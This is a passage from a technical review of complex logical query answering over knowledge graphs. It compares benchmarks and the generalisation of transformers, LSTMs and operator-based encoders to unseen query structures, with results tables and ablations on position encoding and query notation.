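| NELL995 | 63,361 | 200 | 142,804 | 80, 10, 10 |

Only NELL995 has an exact 8:1:1 split. The Never-Ending Language Learning system extracted its facts from web pages. The other two graphs, FB15k and FB15k-237, come from Freebase. FB15k-237 leaves out FB15k relations that nearly duplicate or reverse another relation, because a model could use them to infer a withheld fact from its near-duplicate or inverse in the training data. Zheng and colleagues describe even FB15k, the largest graph in their experiments, as medium-sized, and leave open whether their results hold for much larger graphs.

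The graphs also differ in density. FB15k has about 40 facts per entity and NELL995 only about two, so the number of entities reached grows much faster with each hop on FB15k. In the test queries of Ren and colleagues, going from one hop to two raises the average number of answers from 10.8 to 255.6 on FB15k, but only from 8.5 to 56.6 on NELL995. Wang and colleagues, following the BetaE benchmark, kept only queries with at most 100 answers. Bai and colleagues dropped this limit, which they consider poorly justified. They argue that it may bias the sample against entities with many links.

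### From nine structures to 741

Ren and Leskovec's BetaE benchmark adds five structures with negation to the training set but holds out the same four structures as Query2Box: ip, pi, 2u and up. Bai and colleagues object that all four involve operators that the training queries lack, so the benchmark cannot measure how well a model recombines what it has learned. This is true of 2u and up, since no training query contains "or", but ip and pi use only projection and intersection, which are both in the training set.

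The effect of leaving "or" out of the training queries depends on the model. Query2Box needs no trained module for "or", but a sequence encoder would represent it with a token vector that no training query had adjusted. The encoder's failure on queries containing "or" would therefore not be evidence about composition.

For their own benchmark, SQE, Bai and colleagues trained on 29 structures with one or two anchors and tested on 29 more with three anchors. Every operator now occurs in training, but every unseen structure has more anchors than any seen one, so a low score could come from the new arrangement or from the larger size.

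These benchmarks contain only queries that a sequence of set operations can answer. To include other queries, Yin and colleagues describe a query as a graph whose nodes are anchors and variables and whose edges are facts. Their program connects the variables, adds extra edges, attaches up to three anchors and negates at most one edge. It then discards duplicates and structures with redundant parts. The resulting benchmark, EFOk-CQA, has 741 structures, 251 with one free variable and 490 with two. The answers to a query with two free variables are pairs, such as two colleagues who have written a paper together and were born in the same country. The benchmark has no structures with "or", because any query with "or" can be split into parts without it.

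Zheng and colleagues stay with one free variable but include three features that the nested notation of EFO-1-QA cannot express:

- Repeated edges, where two facts link the same pair of variables, as in the 2m structure.
- Cycles, as in "Which university employs both a prize winner and a co-author of that winner who was born in Rome?" The winner, the co-author and the university form a closed loop.
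- Unanchored variables, as in "Which prize winners have a recorded birthplace?" Some city must fill the place of the birthplace, but no chain of facts leads to it from an anchor, only from the answer.

| Benchmark | Structures in training | Structures in the test | Features | Answers scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query2Box | 5 | the same 5 and 4 unseen | and, or | missing-fact |
| BetaE | 10 | the same 10 and 4 unseen | and, or, not | missing-fact |
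| EFO-1-QA | BetaE's 10 | 301, including those 10 | and, or, not | missing-fact |
| SQE | 29 | the same 29 and 29 unseen | and, or, not | both kinds |
| EFOk-CQA | those of earlier benchmarks | 741 | and, not, repeated edges, cycles, unanchored variables, two free variables | missing-fact |
| Zheng and colleagues | 23 | the same 23 and 32 unseen | and, or, not, repeated edges, cycles, unanchored variables | both kinds |

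Four of the six benchmarks score only missing-fact answers, so they cannot test entailment in the strict sense.

Zheng and colleagues composed the 32 unseen structures from operators and features that all appear in the 23 training structures. The seen and unseen structures overlap in size, whereas SQE uses size to separate them. Some unseen structures contain three facts, while the largest seen structure contains six. By a count of the formulas, the unseen structures are still larger on average (4.5 facts, compared with 3.0), and more of them contain negation (16 of 32, compared with 6 of 23). Only 12 of the 32 unseen structures fit the nested notation, which puts models designed around set operations at a disadvantage on the other 20.

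### Ten training structures and 301 test structures

Wang and colleagues used EFO-1-QA to test BetaE and LogicE (the model from *Logic Embeddings for Complex Query Answering*), two operator-by-operator encoders trained on BetaE's ten query structures. On FB15k-237, BetaE's MRR is 15.4 on its own benchmark and 9.7 on EFO-1-QA, while LogicE's falls from 16.3 to 10.5. On the other two graphs, MRR falls by a similar 33 to 41 per cent.

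The two averages cover very different collections of structures, so the difference between them does not necessarily show a failure to generalise. Nine out of ten structures in EFO-1-QA have three anchors, compared with two out of fourteen in the BetaE benchmark. Comparing scores within EFO-1-QA is fairer. The largest group contains 169 structures with three anchors and a chain of three hops, none of which was in the training set. BetaE averages 9.3 on this group and 9.6 on 3p, a three-hop chain that it was trained on. For LogicE, the figures are 10.1 and 10.2. This fits the gradual decline one would expect from models that reuse the same modules for every structure. The comparison is imperfect because the larger structures usually have extra conditions, which can make the answers easier to find.

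A third model, NewLook, replaces "not" with an operator for the difference between two sets. Its original paper reports that 37.0 per cent of answers rank first. Wang and colleagues built their own version, tested it on EFO-1-QA, and found 4.8 per cent on FB15k-237. They suggest their figure is lower because their test is harder and because their version prevents information about the test answers from leaking into the model.

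#### Negation

On the BetaE benchmark's FB15k-237 queries, the BetaE model scores 20.9 without negation and 5.4 with it. On EFO-1-QA, the scores are 11.8 and 7.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that the five negated structures in the BetaE benchmark are unrepresentative and that negated queries are not significantly harder. The first conclusion is well supported, since the same model does better on negated queries when the benchmark includes more kinds of them. The second is too strong, because BetaE still scores 4.3 points lower on negated queries on FB15k-237, and both BetaE and LogicE score lower on them on the other two graphs. At most, the results show that negation is much less of an obstacle than the five structures suggested.

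#### Equivalent forms of one query

Wang and colleagues also rewrote each query in up to nine equivalent forms. For example, one form of "Who won the Prize or was born in Rome?" uses a union, and another uses De Morgan's law to replace the union with three negations and an intersection.

The models score differently on logically equivalent forms of the same query. On FB15k, BetaE has an MRR of 20.3 when "or" comes last, as in disjunctive normal form, and 17.2 when De Morgan's law removes it. Scores also differ slightly between combining three sets in one step and combining two of them before adding the third.

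No form is best for every query structure. When LogicE is tested on FB15k-237, disjunctive normal form scores higher than the De Morgan form for 88 per cent of structures and lower for the other 12 per cent. The most successful form, which also merges neighbouring intersections and unions, beats the original form only 57 per cent of the time. These differences are direct evidence that the modules only approximate the logical operators, because exact operators would give every form the same score. A benchmark score therefore depends partly on how the builders chose to write the queries.

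### Which shapes are hard

Yin and colleagues tested six existing models on EFOk-CQA. They had to adapt the operator-by-operator encoders because these cannot represent a cycle or a repeated edge exactly. The adapted versions process the variables in a fixed order and intersect everything that leads to each one. This is an approximation, but it still produces a ranking.

Queries with one free variable get easier with more anchors and harder with more existential variables. On FB15k-237, BetaE averages 11.1 with one anchor and 24.8 with three. Among structures with two existential variables, BetaE scores 30.5 on those with a cycle, 18.8 on those with neither a cycle nor a repeated edge, and 18.1 on those with a repeated edge. The order is the same for all six models, even though cyclic queries are the hardest kind for exact search. Yin and colleagues conjecture that a cycle gives the model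 more information by adding a new constraint, while a repeated edge only tightens an existing one.

A model can therefore score higher on an unfamiliar query structure than on a familiar one. BetaE averages 20.7 overall on these one-variable queries, compared with 15.4 on its own benchmark and 9.7 on EFO-1-QA, all on FB15k-237 and for answers that depend on missing facts. A score on unseen structures means little without another model's score on the same queries.

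Yin and colleagues also argue that earlier benchmarks are biased because they contain neither cycles nor repeated edges. To support this, they compare CQD, which trains only on single facts, with LMPNN, which trains a network to pass one-hop predictions along the query graph. LMPNN generally does better on the familiar shapes but worse on cycles and repeated edges, perhaps because its training queries had none. But with two existential variables, LMPNN also scores slightly lower on the familiar shapes (19.4 against 20.5), so the number of variables may explain part of its weaker performance.

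These models still mostly fail on queries with two free variables. FIT, the search method with the best one-variable results, places 54.3 per cent of the correct entities in the top ten when each variable is scored separately, but an estimated 6.4 per cent of the correct pairs. The second figure is an estimate because the models rank single entities and cannot score pairs.

### What "limited" training queries means

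When Zheng and colleagues write that transformers learn the operators from "limited training queries", the limit is on the number of structures. The number of examples is large. For each graph, they take every one-hop query on the training facts and twice as many queries for each of the other 22 seen structures. On FB15k-237, this gives

149,689 + 22 × 299,378 = 6,736,005 training queries.

The same calculation gives about 12.3 million training queries for FB15k and 4.9 million for NELL995. SQE has more structures, and each structure other than one-hop has three times as many training queries as one-hop does, for a total of about 12.7 million on FB15k-237. The test sets are much smaller, with 5,000 queries per structure on FB15k-237.

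Every operator appears often in these training data. In Zheng and colleagues' training set for FB15k-237, about 1.8 million queries contain "not" and about 600,000 contain "or", but "not" occurs in only six structures and "or" in only two, 2u and up. Sampling more queries from the same 23 structures would add new entities and relations but no new arrangements of operators. Adding structures would provide new arrangements, although Wang and colleagues found that this can help some queries and harm others. The 16 unseen structures with "not" therefore test whether a model can use the operator in new structures after seeing it often in only six.

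## Transformers compared with other models on unseen structures

Transformers usually lead on the structures they trained on. Their record on new structures is mixed and depends on how they receive the query. BiQE, which splits a query into paths, is an early example. Kotnis and colleagues trained it on the five Query2Box structures and tested it on two graphs. On those structures, it placed more correct answers in the top three than Query2Box in nine of ten comparisons. On the unseen structures ip and pi, it trailed Query2Box in three of four comparisons and led in the fourth by 11.0 per cent to 10.8.

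### Transformers that receive the query as a graph

The next transformer, kgTransformer, did better. In *Mask and Reason*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave it each query as a small graph instead of a string. Entities, variables and relations are nodes, and each node exchanges information only with its neighbours, so the model does not have to work out which fact connects to which. The researchers pre-trained the model to predict hidden entities in sampled pieces of the knowledge graph, then trained it on the five Query2Box structures. The table shows the average percentage of missing-fact answers that each model ranked in the top three on the four unseen structures. For CQD, each figure is the better result from two versions.

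| Graph | Model | ip | pi | 2u | up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | Query2Box | 10.8 | 20.5 | 23.9 | 19.3 |
| FB15k-237 | CQD | 14.6 | 24.9 | 28.4 | 13.2 |
| FB15k-237 | kgTransformer | 18.9 | 28.6 | 26.3 | 21.4 |
| NELL995 | Query2Box | 13.2 | 21.2 | 36.9 | 16.3 |
| NELL995 | CQD | 19.6 | 30.2 | 53.1 | 19.4 |
| NELL995 | kgTransformer | 20.3 | 30.6 | 46.9 | 27.0 |

The results on union queries (2u and up) do not test whether kgTransformer learned to handle "or". Liu and colleagues rewrote these queries in disjunctive normal form, ran the model on each part separately, and gave every entity its best rank across the parts. A 2u query then amounts to two one-hop queries, and kgTransformer also scores lower than CQD on one-hop queries (45.9 against 51.2 on FB15k-237).

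Pre-training also makes it less clear that ip and pi were new to the model. On FB15k-237, the sampled pieces could have any shape, including these two. On NELL995, Liu and colleagues used only pieces shaped like the five training structures, so ip and pi were new. kgTransformer's lead over CQD on NELL995 is 0.7 points for ip and 0.4 for pi, compared with 4.3 and 3.7 on FB15k-237. The two graphs differ in other ways, but this pattern suggests that exposure to varied shapes produced part of the gain. Without pre-training, kgTransformer's average over all nine structures is slightly below Query2Box's on both graphs. Liu and colleagues also chose the best saved version of the model separately for each structure, using validation queries that included the unseen structures.

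*Query2Triple* (2023) describes another transformer that receives the query's shape directly. It adjusts the attention between two nodes according to the number and direction of the links between them. The transformer outputs a pair of vectors that stand in for an entity and a relation, and a link predictor with frozen weights uses them to rank the answers as it would for a one-hop question. After training on BetaE's ten structures, the model had the highest missing-fact MRR on all four unseen structures on FB15k, with 47.7 on ip against 43.0 for the next best model. On NELL995, it had the highest on two of the four.

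### Transformers that receive the query as a string

Bai and colleagues gave SQE's sequence encoders no such help, only a string of tokens. The table shows MRR on FB15k-237 for SQE's 29 seen structures and its 29 unseen ones, which have more anchors. FuzzQE and Neural MLP encode a query one operator at a time. FuzzQE computes "and", "or" and "not" with fuzzy-logic formulas, while Neural MLP uses small trained networks.

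| Model | Training-graph, seen | Training-graph, unseen | Missing-fact, seen | Missing-fact, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaE | 32.5 | 23.0 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| ConE | 36.7 | 28.1 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| FuzzQE | 45.6 | 34.7 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Neural MLP | 51.1 | 36.9 | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| SQE with LSTM | 56.0 | 33.4 | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| SQE with transformer | 59.2 | 15.1 | 11.3 | 5.0 |
| SQE with transformer, relative positions | 57.0 | 28.8 | 11.1 | 7.8 |

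On seen structures, the LSTM and the transformer had higher training-graph scores than all six earlier models on all three graphs. On unseen structures, the LSTM scored lower than Neural MLP on all three graphs and lower than FuzzQE on two. The transformer scored lowest, with 13.4 on FB15k, 15.1 on FB15k-237 and 22.2 on NELL995, compared with 29.3, 33.4 and 60.1 for the LSTM. For missing-fact answers, the LSTM was within 1.5 points of the best earlier model and slightly ahead on NELL995.

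The transformer also failed on unseen structures without "or" and "not". In a separate experiment that used only projection and intersection, its training-graph score on NELL995 fell from 90.2 on seen structures to 34.8 on unseen ones, while the LSTM's fell only from 87.0 to 85.2. The transformer had evidently stored the facts, so its difficulty was with the new query strings.

Bai and colleagues suspected that the transformer did poorly on unseen structures because of how it represents token order. The standard method, absolute encoding, gives the index of each token. They replaced it with relative encoding, which represents the distance between each pair of tokens. The transformer's score on unseen structures roughly doubled on every graph but stayed below the LSTM's.

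### The four-cell results

Zheng and colleagues compared nine models on their 23 seen and 32 unseen structures. Five are earlier models: BetaE, ConE, CQD, LMPNN and SQE's LSTM. The other four are transformers, each with a different way of representing word order. Two use the absolute and relative encodings just described. Before attention compares two tokens' vectors, the rotary version rotates each vector by an angle that depends on its token's position, so the result reflects the distance between the tokens. The disentangled version keeps separate vectors for a token's content and its position.

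The transformers are small, with three layers each. The relative version has 14.7 million trainable parameters, compared with 8.8 million for the LSTM, 11.5 million for LMPNN, 13.7 million for BetaE and 18.9 million for ConE, so size alone cannot explain a lead over ConE. Training took two days on four A100 graphics processors, in batches of 1,024 queries. To discourage overconfidence, the loss used label smoothing, which moves a tenth of the target probability from the correct answer to the other entities.

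These are the results on FB15k-237. "Kept" is the unseen score as a percentage of the seen score, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Training-graph, seen | Training-graph, unseen | Kept | Missing-fact, seen | Missing-fact, unseen | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaE | 27.4 | 23.3 | 85% | 16.7 | 13.1 | 78% |
| ConE | 34.9 | 27.3 | 78% | 18.5 | 14.2 | 77% |
| CQD | 32.8 | 20.2 | 62% | 14.1 | 8.6 | 61% |
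| LMPNN | 26.6 | 22.3 | 84% | 16.4 | 12.4 | 76% |
| LSTM | 45.8 | 32.3 | 71% | 17.9 | 14.6 | 82% |
| Transformer, absolute | 54.4 | 20.8 | 38% | 19.9 | 9.0 | 45% |
| Transformer, disentangled | 59.0 | 21.3 | 36% | 20.0 | 8.7 | 44% |
| Transformer, rotary | 54.3 | 36.7 | 68% | 19.8 | 15.4 | 78% |
| Transformer, relative | 54.8 | 37.7 | 69% | 20.0 | 15.8 | 79% |

All four transformers outperform the other models on seen structures, but only two still do so on unseen ones. The absolute and relative versions score 54.4 and 54.8 on seen structures but are 17 points apart on unseen ones. Zheng and colleagues attribute the advantage of the relative and rotary versions to their use of distances between tokens, which carry over to strings of unfamiliar length.

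The relative version scores higher on structures it was not trained on (37.7) than ConE does on structures it was trained on (34.9). It also scores higher than the LSTM, although it scored lower in Bai and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason for the reversal is the notation. Zheng and colleagues write a query as a list of facts joined by "and" or "or", while SQE uses nested brackets. The two benchmarks also hold out different structures.

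#### Missing-fact answers

Scores on answers that depend on missing facts are much lower and closer together. On unseen structures, the relative transformer scores 15.8, the LSTM 14.6 and ConE 14.2. Every model has to predict the withheld facts, and handling the operators correctly cannot make up for a wrong prediction. Operators still matter, because the absolute transformer falls from 19.9 on seen structures to 9.0 on unseen ones, even though both require predicting the same kinds of facts.

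A low score like this may also come partly from favouring popular answers. *Counting Still Counts* (Brunink, Daza and colleagues, 2025) compared five trained models with an untrained method, which replaces the anchors in a query with variables and ranks each entity by the number of paths that lead to it. For "In which cities does Ada work?", it would favour the cities where the most people work. On a harder set of FB15k-237 queries, this method and ConE both scored 3.9 on 3p, but ConE scored higher on ip (7.9 to 5.3) and pi (3.8 to 1.8). The comparison included no sequence transformer, and Zheng and colleagues' benchmark has no counting baseline, so it is unknown how much of the 15.8 simple counting could achieve.

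#### The other two graphs

The models rank in much the same order on FB15k and NELL995. Each cell shows a model's score on seen structures, its score on unseen structures, and the share of the seen score it keeps on unseen ones.

| Model | FB15k, training-graph | FB15k, missing-fact | NELL995, training-graph | NELL995, missing-fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaE | 26.9 → 22.4 (83%) | 18.5 → 13.5 (73%) | 40.9 → 32.3 (79%) | 16.7 → 11.1 (66%) |
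| ConE | 35.5 → 27.2 (77%) | 22.0 → 15.6 (71%) | 46.1 → 38.3 (83%) | 17.9 → 12.8 (72%) |
| CQD | 33.1 → 21.5 (65%) | 20.7 → 11.2 (54%) | 42.9 → 28.9 (67%) | 14.7 → 8.3 (56%) |
| LMPNN | 32.5 → 24.3 (75%) | 21.0 → 13.9 (66%) | 42.8 → 32.1 (75%) | 17.1 → 11.6 (68%) |
| LSTM | 39.9 → 31.5 (79%) | 26.3 → 18.5 (70%) | 65.1 → 48.3 (74%) | 17.8 → 12.5 (70%) |
| Transformer, absolute | 46.9 → 21.8 (46%) | 31.9 → 13.2 (41%) | 68.8 → 25.8 (38%) | 18.9 → 8.3 (44%) |
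| Transformer, disentangled | 51.7 → 23.7 (46%) | 33.3 → 13.6 (41%) | 73.6 → 29.7 (40%) | 19.3 → 8.7 (45%) |
| Transformer, rotary | 50.1 → 34.6 (69%) | 32.7 → 20.8 (64%) | 69.4 → 50.6 (73%) | 19.3 → 13.2 (68%) |
| Transformer, relative | 48.1 → 35.4 (74%) | 32.3 → 21.5 (67%) | 68.0 → 49.8 (73%) | 18.7 → 13.4 (72%) |

The rotary version slightly outperforms the relative one for training-graph answers on NELL995. It beats the LSTM there by 2.3 points, the smallest margin between the best transformer and the LSTM on the three graphs. In these results, transformers have a consistent but modest advantage over the LSTM, an older kind of sequence encoder with fewer parameters.

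### Decoders and deeper models

The transformers above are encoders, in which every token can use information from every other token. Large language models are usually decoders, in which a token can use only the tokens before it. Zheng and colleagues also tested a decoder and a model with both an encoder and a decoder. The table shows the results on FB15k-237.

| Architecture | Positions | Training-graph, seen | Training-graph, unseen | Missing-fact, seen | Missing-fact, unseen |
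|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Absolute | 54.4 | 20.8 | 20.0 | 9.0 |
| Decoder | Absolute | 55.2 | 21.9 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| Encoder | Relative | 54.8 | 37.7 | 20.0 | 15.8 |
| Encoder and decoder | Relative | 44.5 | 33.5 | 19.9 | 15.8 |

With absolute positions, the decoder does slightly better than the encoder on unseen structures on all three graphs, but by at most 2.5 points. How position is encoded matters far more than the choice between encoder and decoder. Zheng and colleagues did not test a decoder with relative positions, so their results are weak evidence about the decoders in current language models, many of which use rotary positions. The combined model is weaker than the relative encoder at training-graph answers on every graph, although on NELL995 it scores slightly higher on missing facts for unseen structures, 13.7 to 13.4.

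Extra layers also made little difference. On FB15k-237, the training-graph scores for three, six and twelve layers are:

| Positions | Structures | 3 layers | 6 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Seen | 54.4 | 57.2 | 48.9 |
| Absolute | Unseen | 20.8 | 23.0 | 24.4 |
| Relative | Seen | 54.8 | 56.7 | 48.6 |
| Relative | Unseen | 37.7 | 38.0 | 35.0 |

With absolute positions, the score on unseen structures rises with depth, but at twelve layers it is still 13 points below the score of the three-layer model with relative positions. Both twelve-layer models do worse on seen structures than the shallower ones, which suggests that their training went less well. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from depth.

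The benchmark may also require little depth from a model, because its longest chain has only three relations in both the training and the test structures. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) treats longer chains as a separate problem. It uses transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and tests them on chains with more hops than any in training, a task on which ordinary transformers have struggled.

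### The highest score and the smallest loss

A transformer has the highest training-graph score on unseen structures in all three datasets, the relative version on FB15k-237 and FB15k and the rotary version on NELL995. However, an operator-by-operator encoder always keeps the largest share of its score when moving from seen to unseen structures. BetaE keeps 85 per cent on FB15k-237 and 83 per cent on FB15k, and ConE keeps 83 per cent on NELL995.

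For anyone who wants correct answers, a model's score matters more than the share of it that the model keeps on unseen structures. BetaE loses little on FB15k-237, but it scores only 27.4 on seen structures. A model that scored 10 on both groups would keep 100 per cent of its score and be useless. BetaE and ConE are also at a disadvantage on structures that set operations cannot express, which are more common among the unseen structures.

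The share of its score that a model keeps on unseen structures is more informative about what it has learned than the score itself. The relative transformer keeps a smaller share than BetaE, so some of its skill on seen structures is probably specific to those structures. If it applied general rules equally well to all structures, it should keep a larger share than BetaE, because its better recall of facts should help most on long queries, where one missing fact is enough to lose an answer. Memorised one-hop questions cannot account for much of the structure-specific skill, since one structure out of 23 adds at most 4.3 points to the average.

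On FB15k-237, the relative transformer leads ConE by 19.9 points on seen structures and by 10.4 on unseen ones, so it keeps about half of its lead. It also keeps about half on NELL995, and about two thirds on FB15k. For missing-fact answers, the two models keep similar shares of their seen-structure scores on all three graphs, so ConE's operator-by-operator design has a clear advantage in retention only for training-graph answers.

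### How hard are the unseen structures?

Each of these percentages compares scores on two different sets of structures. Zheng and colleagues did not train any model on the 32 unseen structures, so the results do not show how well the same model would do on them after training. A fall from 54.8 to 37.7 could mean that the transformer has trouble with new structures, that these structures are harder for any model, or both.

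CQD gives a rough indication of how much harder the unseen structures are. It trains only on single facts, so the multi-hop structures in both groups are equally new to it, yet its average on FB15k-237 is 38 per cent lower on the unseen structures than on the seen ones. Even if it scored a perfect 100 on the one-hop structure, its average on the unseen structures would be only 68 per cent of its average on the other 22 seen structures. Novelty cannot explain this loss, but the unseen structures are longer on average and more of them contain "not". Weaknesses in CQD's own handling of "not" or in its search may exaggerate the effect of these differences.

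The four earlier models that are not sequence encoders lose between 15 and 38 per cent on FB15k-237. The relative transformer loses 31 per cent, which is within that range, so much of its loss could be because the unseen structures are harder. The absolute transformer loses 62 per cent, which is far outside the range and hard to explain except as a failure to generalise to new structures.

Tsang, Wang and Song (2025), in *Transformers for Complex Query Answering over Knowledge Hypergraphs*, ran the missing control on a smaller scale. A knowledge hypergraph is a knowledge graph in which one fact can link more than two entities, such as three people who wrote a paper together. Tsang and colleagues trained four models on ten query structures, leaving out 3p, 3i, 3in and inp, and then trained them again on all fourteen.

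LSGT is a transformer that encodes the whole query at once. LKHGT, the researchers' own model, works through the query step by step with two transformers, one for projection and "not" and the other for "and" and "or". NQE also goes step by step and uses a transformer for projection, but computes the logical operators with fuzzy-logic formulas. HLMPNN is a version of LMPNN for hypergraphs. The table shows missing-fact MRR on the JF17k hypergraph, first with the structure left out of training and then with it included. The last column gives the average MRR when the four structures were left out as a percentage of the average when they were included.

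| Model | 3p | 3i | 3in | inp | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSGT | 13.1 → 17.8 | 34.9 → 53.7 | 13.5 → 16.4 | 8.4 → 6.1 | 74% |
| LKHGT | 38.8 → 42.8 | 42.7 → 75.2 | 18.3 → 31.6 | 20.7 → 23.2 | 70% |
| NQE | 34.7 → 39.2 | 70.4 → 72.4 | 27.8 → 28.8 | 15.0 → 20.3 | 92% |
| HLMPNN | 12.2 → 13.4 | 47.3 → 48.4 | 14.5 → 15.5 | 10.8 → 11.5 | 96% |

LKHGT has the best scores on 3p and inp when it has not been trained on them, but it does badly on 3i and 3in, which each combine three conditions. It intersects two of the conditions and then intersects the result with the third. In the ten training structures, its "and" module never received the result of an earlier intersection, and Tsang and colleagues attribute the low scores to this unfamiliar input. Processing all three conditions at once did not help. When they replaced the trained module with a fuzzy-logic formula, the score on 3i, still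 without training on that structure, rose from 42.7 to 71.0. A model can therefore run its modules in the correct order and still fail on a new structure, because a trained module may work only on the kinds of input it was trained on.

LSGT is the closest of the four to Zheng and colleagues' transformers, and it loses about a quarter of its score when the structures are new. But it remains well behind LKHGT and NQE even after training on all fourteen structures, so most of its weakness in this comparison is not due to the structures being new. This control matters because a low score on an unseen structure can be mistaken for a failure to generalise. HLMPNN scores 10.8 on inp when that structure is unseen, and training on thousands of inp queries raises the score by less than a point.

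## Ablation studies: what decides whether a transformer generalises

An ablation study changes only one part of a system and measures the difference. Zheng and colleagues tested the position encoding, the query notation, the entity and relation vectors, and the attention mechanism this way. All versions in a comparison answer the same queries, so the difficulty of the unseen structures alone cannot explain a gap between their scores. Unless stated otherwise, scores in this section are MRR for training-graph answers on FB15k-237. Zheng and colleagues give one score per setting, with no range over repeated training runs, so a difference of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence.

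### Four ways to encode position

Attention compares tokens by their vectors and does not otherwise account for their order. If the vectors contained no information about position, the model could not distinguish WorksAt(e1, e2) from WorksAt(e2, e1).

Absolute encoding adds a vector pᵢ, which stands for the i-th position, to the vector xᵢ of the token there. Before scaling, the attention score between tokens i and j becomes

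(xᵢ + pᵢ)W_Q · (xⱼ + pⱼ)W_K,

where W_Q and W_K are the trained matrices that produce the vectors q and k. Multiplying this out gives four terms, three of which contain a position vector and therefore change when a phrase moves. BirthplaceOf and Rome may be the 2nd and 4th tokens of one query and the 12th and 14th of another. Nothing in the formula connects p₂ and p₄ with p₁₂ and p₁₄, so the model has to learn from examples at both places that these pairs mark a relation and its first argument.

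Relative encoding instead uses one trained vector β for each distance between tokens and adds it to k, giving the score qᵢ · (kⱼ + βⱼ₋ᵢ). BirthplaceOf and Rome are two tokens apart in both queries, so both queries use β₂ for this pair. *Iterative Decoding for Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2021) calls this property position invariance. Distances above a chosen maximum usually share one vector.

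Rotary encoding achieves the same result by rotating q and k, two coordinates at a time, through an angle proportional to the token's position. If the angle grows by 10° per position, the vectors at positions 2 and 4 rotate by 20° and 40°, and those at positions 12 and 14 by 120° and 140°. For a given q and k, the dot product after rotation depends only on the difference between the two angles, which is 20° in both cases.

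Disentangled encoding comes from the language model *DeBERTa* (2021). On unseen structures, it scored about as low as the absolute version. One would expect it to behave like the relative version, because its separate position vectors represent relative distances in the original design.

A software setting may explain the low score for disentangled attention. Zheng and colleagues used a ready-made program called DebertaModel. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the program by default turns relative attention off and adds absolute positions to the token vectors. With those defaults, the "disentangled" model would in effect be a second absolute model. Zheng and colleagues do not state which settings they used, so this is only a plausible explanation, but it is a reason not to treat the low score as conclusive evidence against disentangled attention.

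Relative positions had already done better on other compositional tasks. In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021), small transformers got 13.7 per cent of outputs exactly right with absolute positions and 35.4 per cent with a relative version. *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) also found relative positions better on almost all the datasets it tested. But in *On the generalization capacity of neural networks during generic multimodal reasoning* (2024), models trained on shallow tasks failed on deeper ones with either encoding.

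### Reversing the clauses

"Who won the Prize and was not born in Rome?" means the same as "Who was not born in Rome and won the Prize?" Zheng and colleagues tested whether their models treat such pairs alike. They took five seen structures (2p, 3p, ip, pi and 2in), reversed the order of the clauses in the test queries and left the training queries as they were. With & for "and" and ! for "not", the 2in example changes from

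(Winner(Prize,f))&(!(BirthplaceOf(Rome,f)))

to

(!(BirthplaceOf(Rome,f)))&(Winner(Prize,f)).

| Positions | Training-graph, original | Training-graph, reversed | Missing-fact, original | Missing-fact, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 54.1 | 27.8 | 18.3 | 9.8 |
| Relative | 54.3 | 54.5 | 17.0 | 16.8 |

The absolute model loses about half its score on reordered queries that need exactly the same facts and logic as the originals. It has not learned that "A and B" equals "B and A", which is perhaps the simplest law of "and". Its 54.1 on the original queries must come largely from rules tied to a fixed word order.

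Reversal does not affect the relative model. It keeps every distance within a clause and changes only the distances between clauses, where the model can use repeated variable names to link them. However, the test covers only one reordering per structure, and the seven clauses of the longest unseen structure can be ordered in 5,040 ways. Shuffling the clauses during training might also fix the absolute model, but Zheng and colleagues do not report trying it. Kotnis and colleagues had avoided the problem in BiQE by numbering each path separately.

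### Unfamiliar lengths or unfamiliar places

Zheng and colleagues attribute the advantage of relative positions to distances carrying over to strings of unfamiliar length, but their own list of structures gives this explanation little support. Only two of the 32 unseen structures are longer than 3cm, the longest structure seen in training, which has six clauses. i3cm has seven clauses, and 3cnm adds a "not" to the same six. The model with absolute positions had been trained on every position that occurs in the other 30.

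The later positions appeared in very few patterns during training. Only two seen structures, 3c and 3cm, have five or more clauses, and both are cycles. They supply about 600,000 training queries, so the late position vectors were trained on many examples, but always with the same arrangement of relations and variables. Sixteen unseen structures have five or more clauses, and most of them have something different in those positions.

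The reversal test suggests the same thing, because it changes the kind of token at each position without changing any lengths. All 23 seen structures begin with a positive fact about an anchor. After reversal, 2p, 3p and ip begin with a fact about variables only, and 2in begins with a negation.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, studied this kind of mismatch directly. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions, such as "sort" and "keep the vowels", to strings of letters, and tested them on new sequences of the same functions. For sequences of k functions, they measured the mismatch between training and test as

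D = (1/k) Σⱼ KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ)),

where Tⱼ is the function in place j and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. D is zero if every function is equally common at every place in training and test. Accuracy fell steadily as D rose. Among models that wrote out the result after each function, those with absolute positions suffered more than those with relative ones.

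This supports the view that the absolute model fails mainly because of unfamiliar positions. However, Zheng and colleagues' transformers give only a final answer, and Pruthi and colleagues found that models of this kind scored zero when the functions were random letter substitutions and no new sequence had the same overall effect as a training sequence. Where such models did well, the new sequences were mostly equivalent to training sequences, at least for many inputs.

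Some of the unseen logical structures also have near-equivalents among the seen ones. For example, "Which prize winners not born in Rome have a recorded spouse?" has the structure 3inl. Dropping its unanchored condition, having a recorded spouse, leaves the seen structure 2in. If most winners have a recorded spouse, a model that ignores this condition will score almost as well. Judging by their formulas, 4 of the 32 unseen structures (pil, ilp, 3inl and pinl) become seen ones when their unanchored condition is dropped. These are too few to explain the relative model's average of 37.7, but the others may overlap more loosely with seen structures.

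### Nested and flat notation

The same query can reach the model in different notations. Here is the running example, which asks for the city of a university that employs a prize winner not born in Rome, in a nested form modelled on the programming language Lisp:

(p,(LocatedIn),(p,(WorksAt),(i,(p,(Winner),(Prize)),(n,(p,(BirthplaceOf),(Rome))))))

The flat form lists the facts side by side:

(Winner(Prize,e1))&(!(BirthplaceOf(Rome,e1)))&(WorksAt(e1,e2))&(LocatedIn(e2,f))

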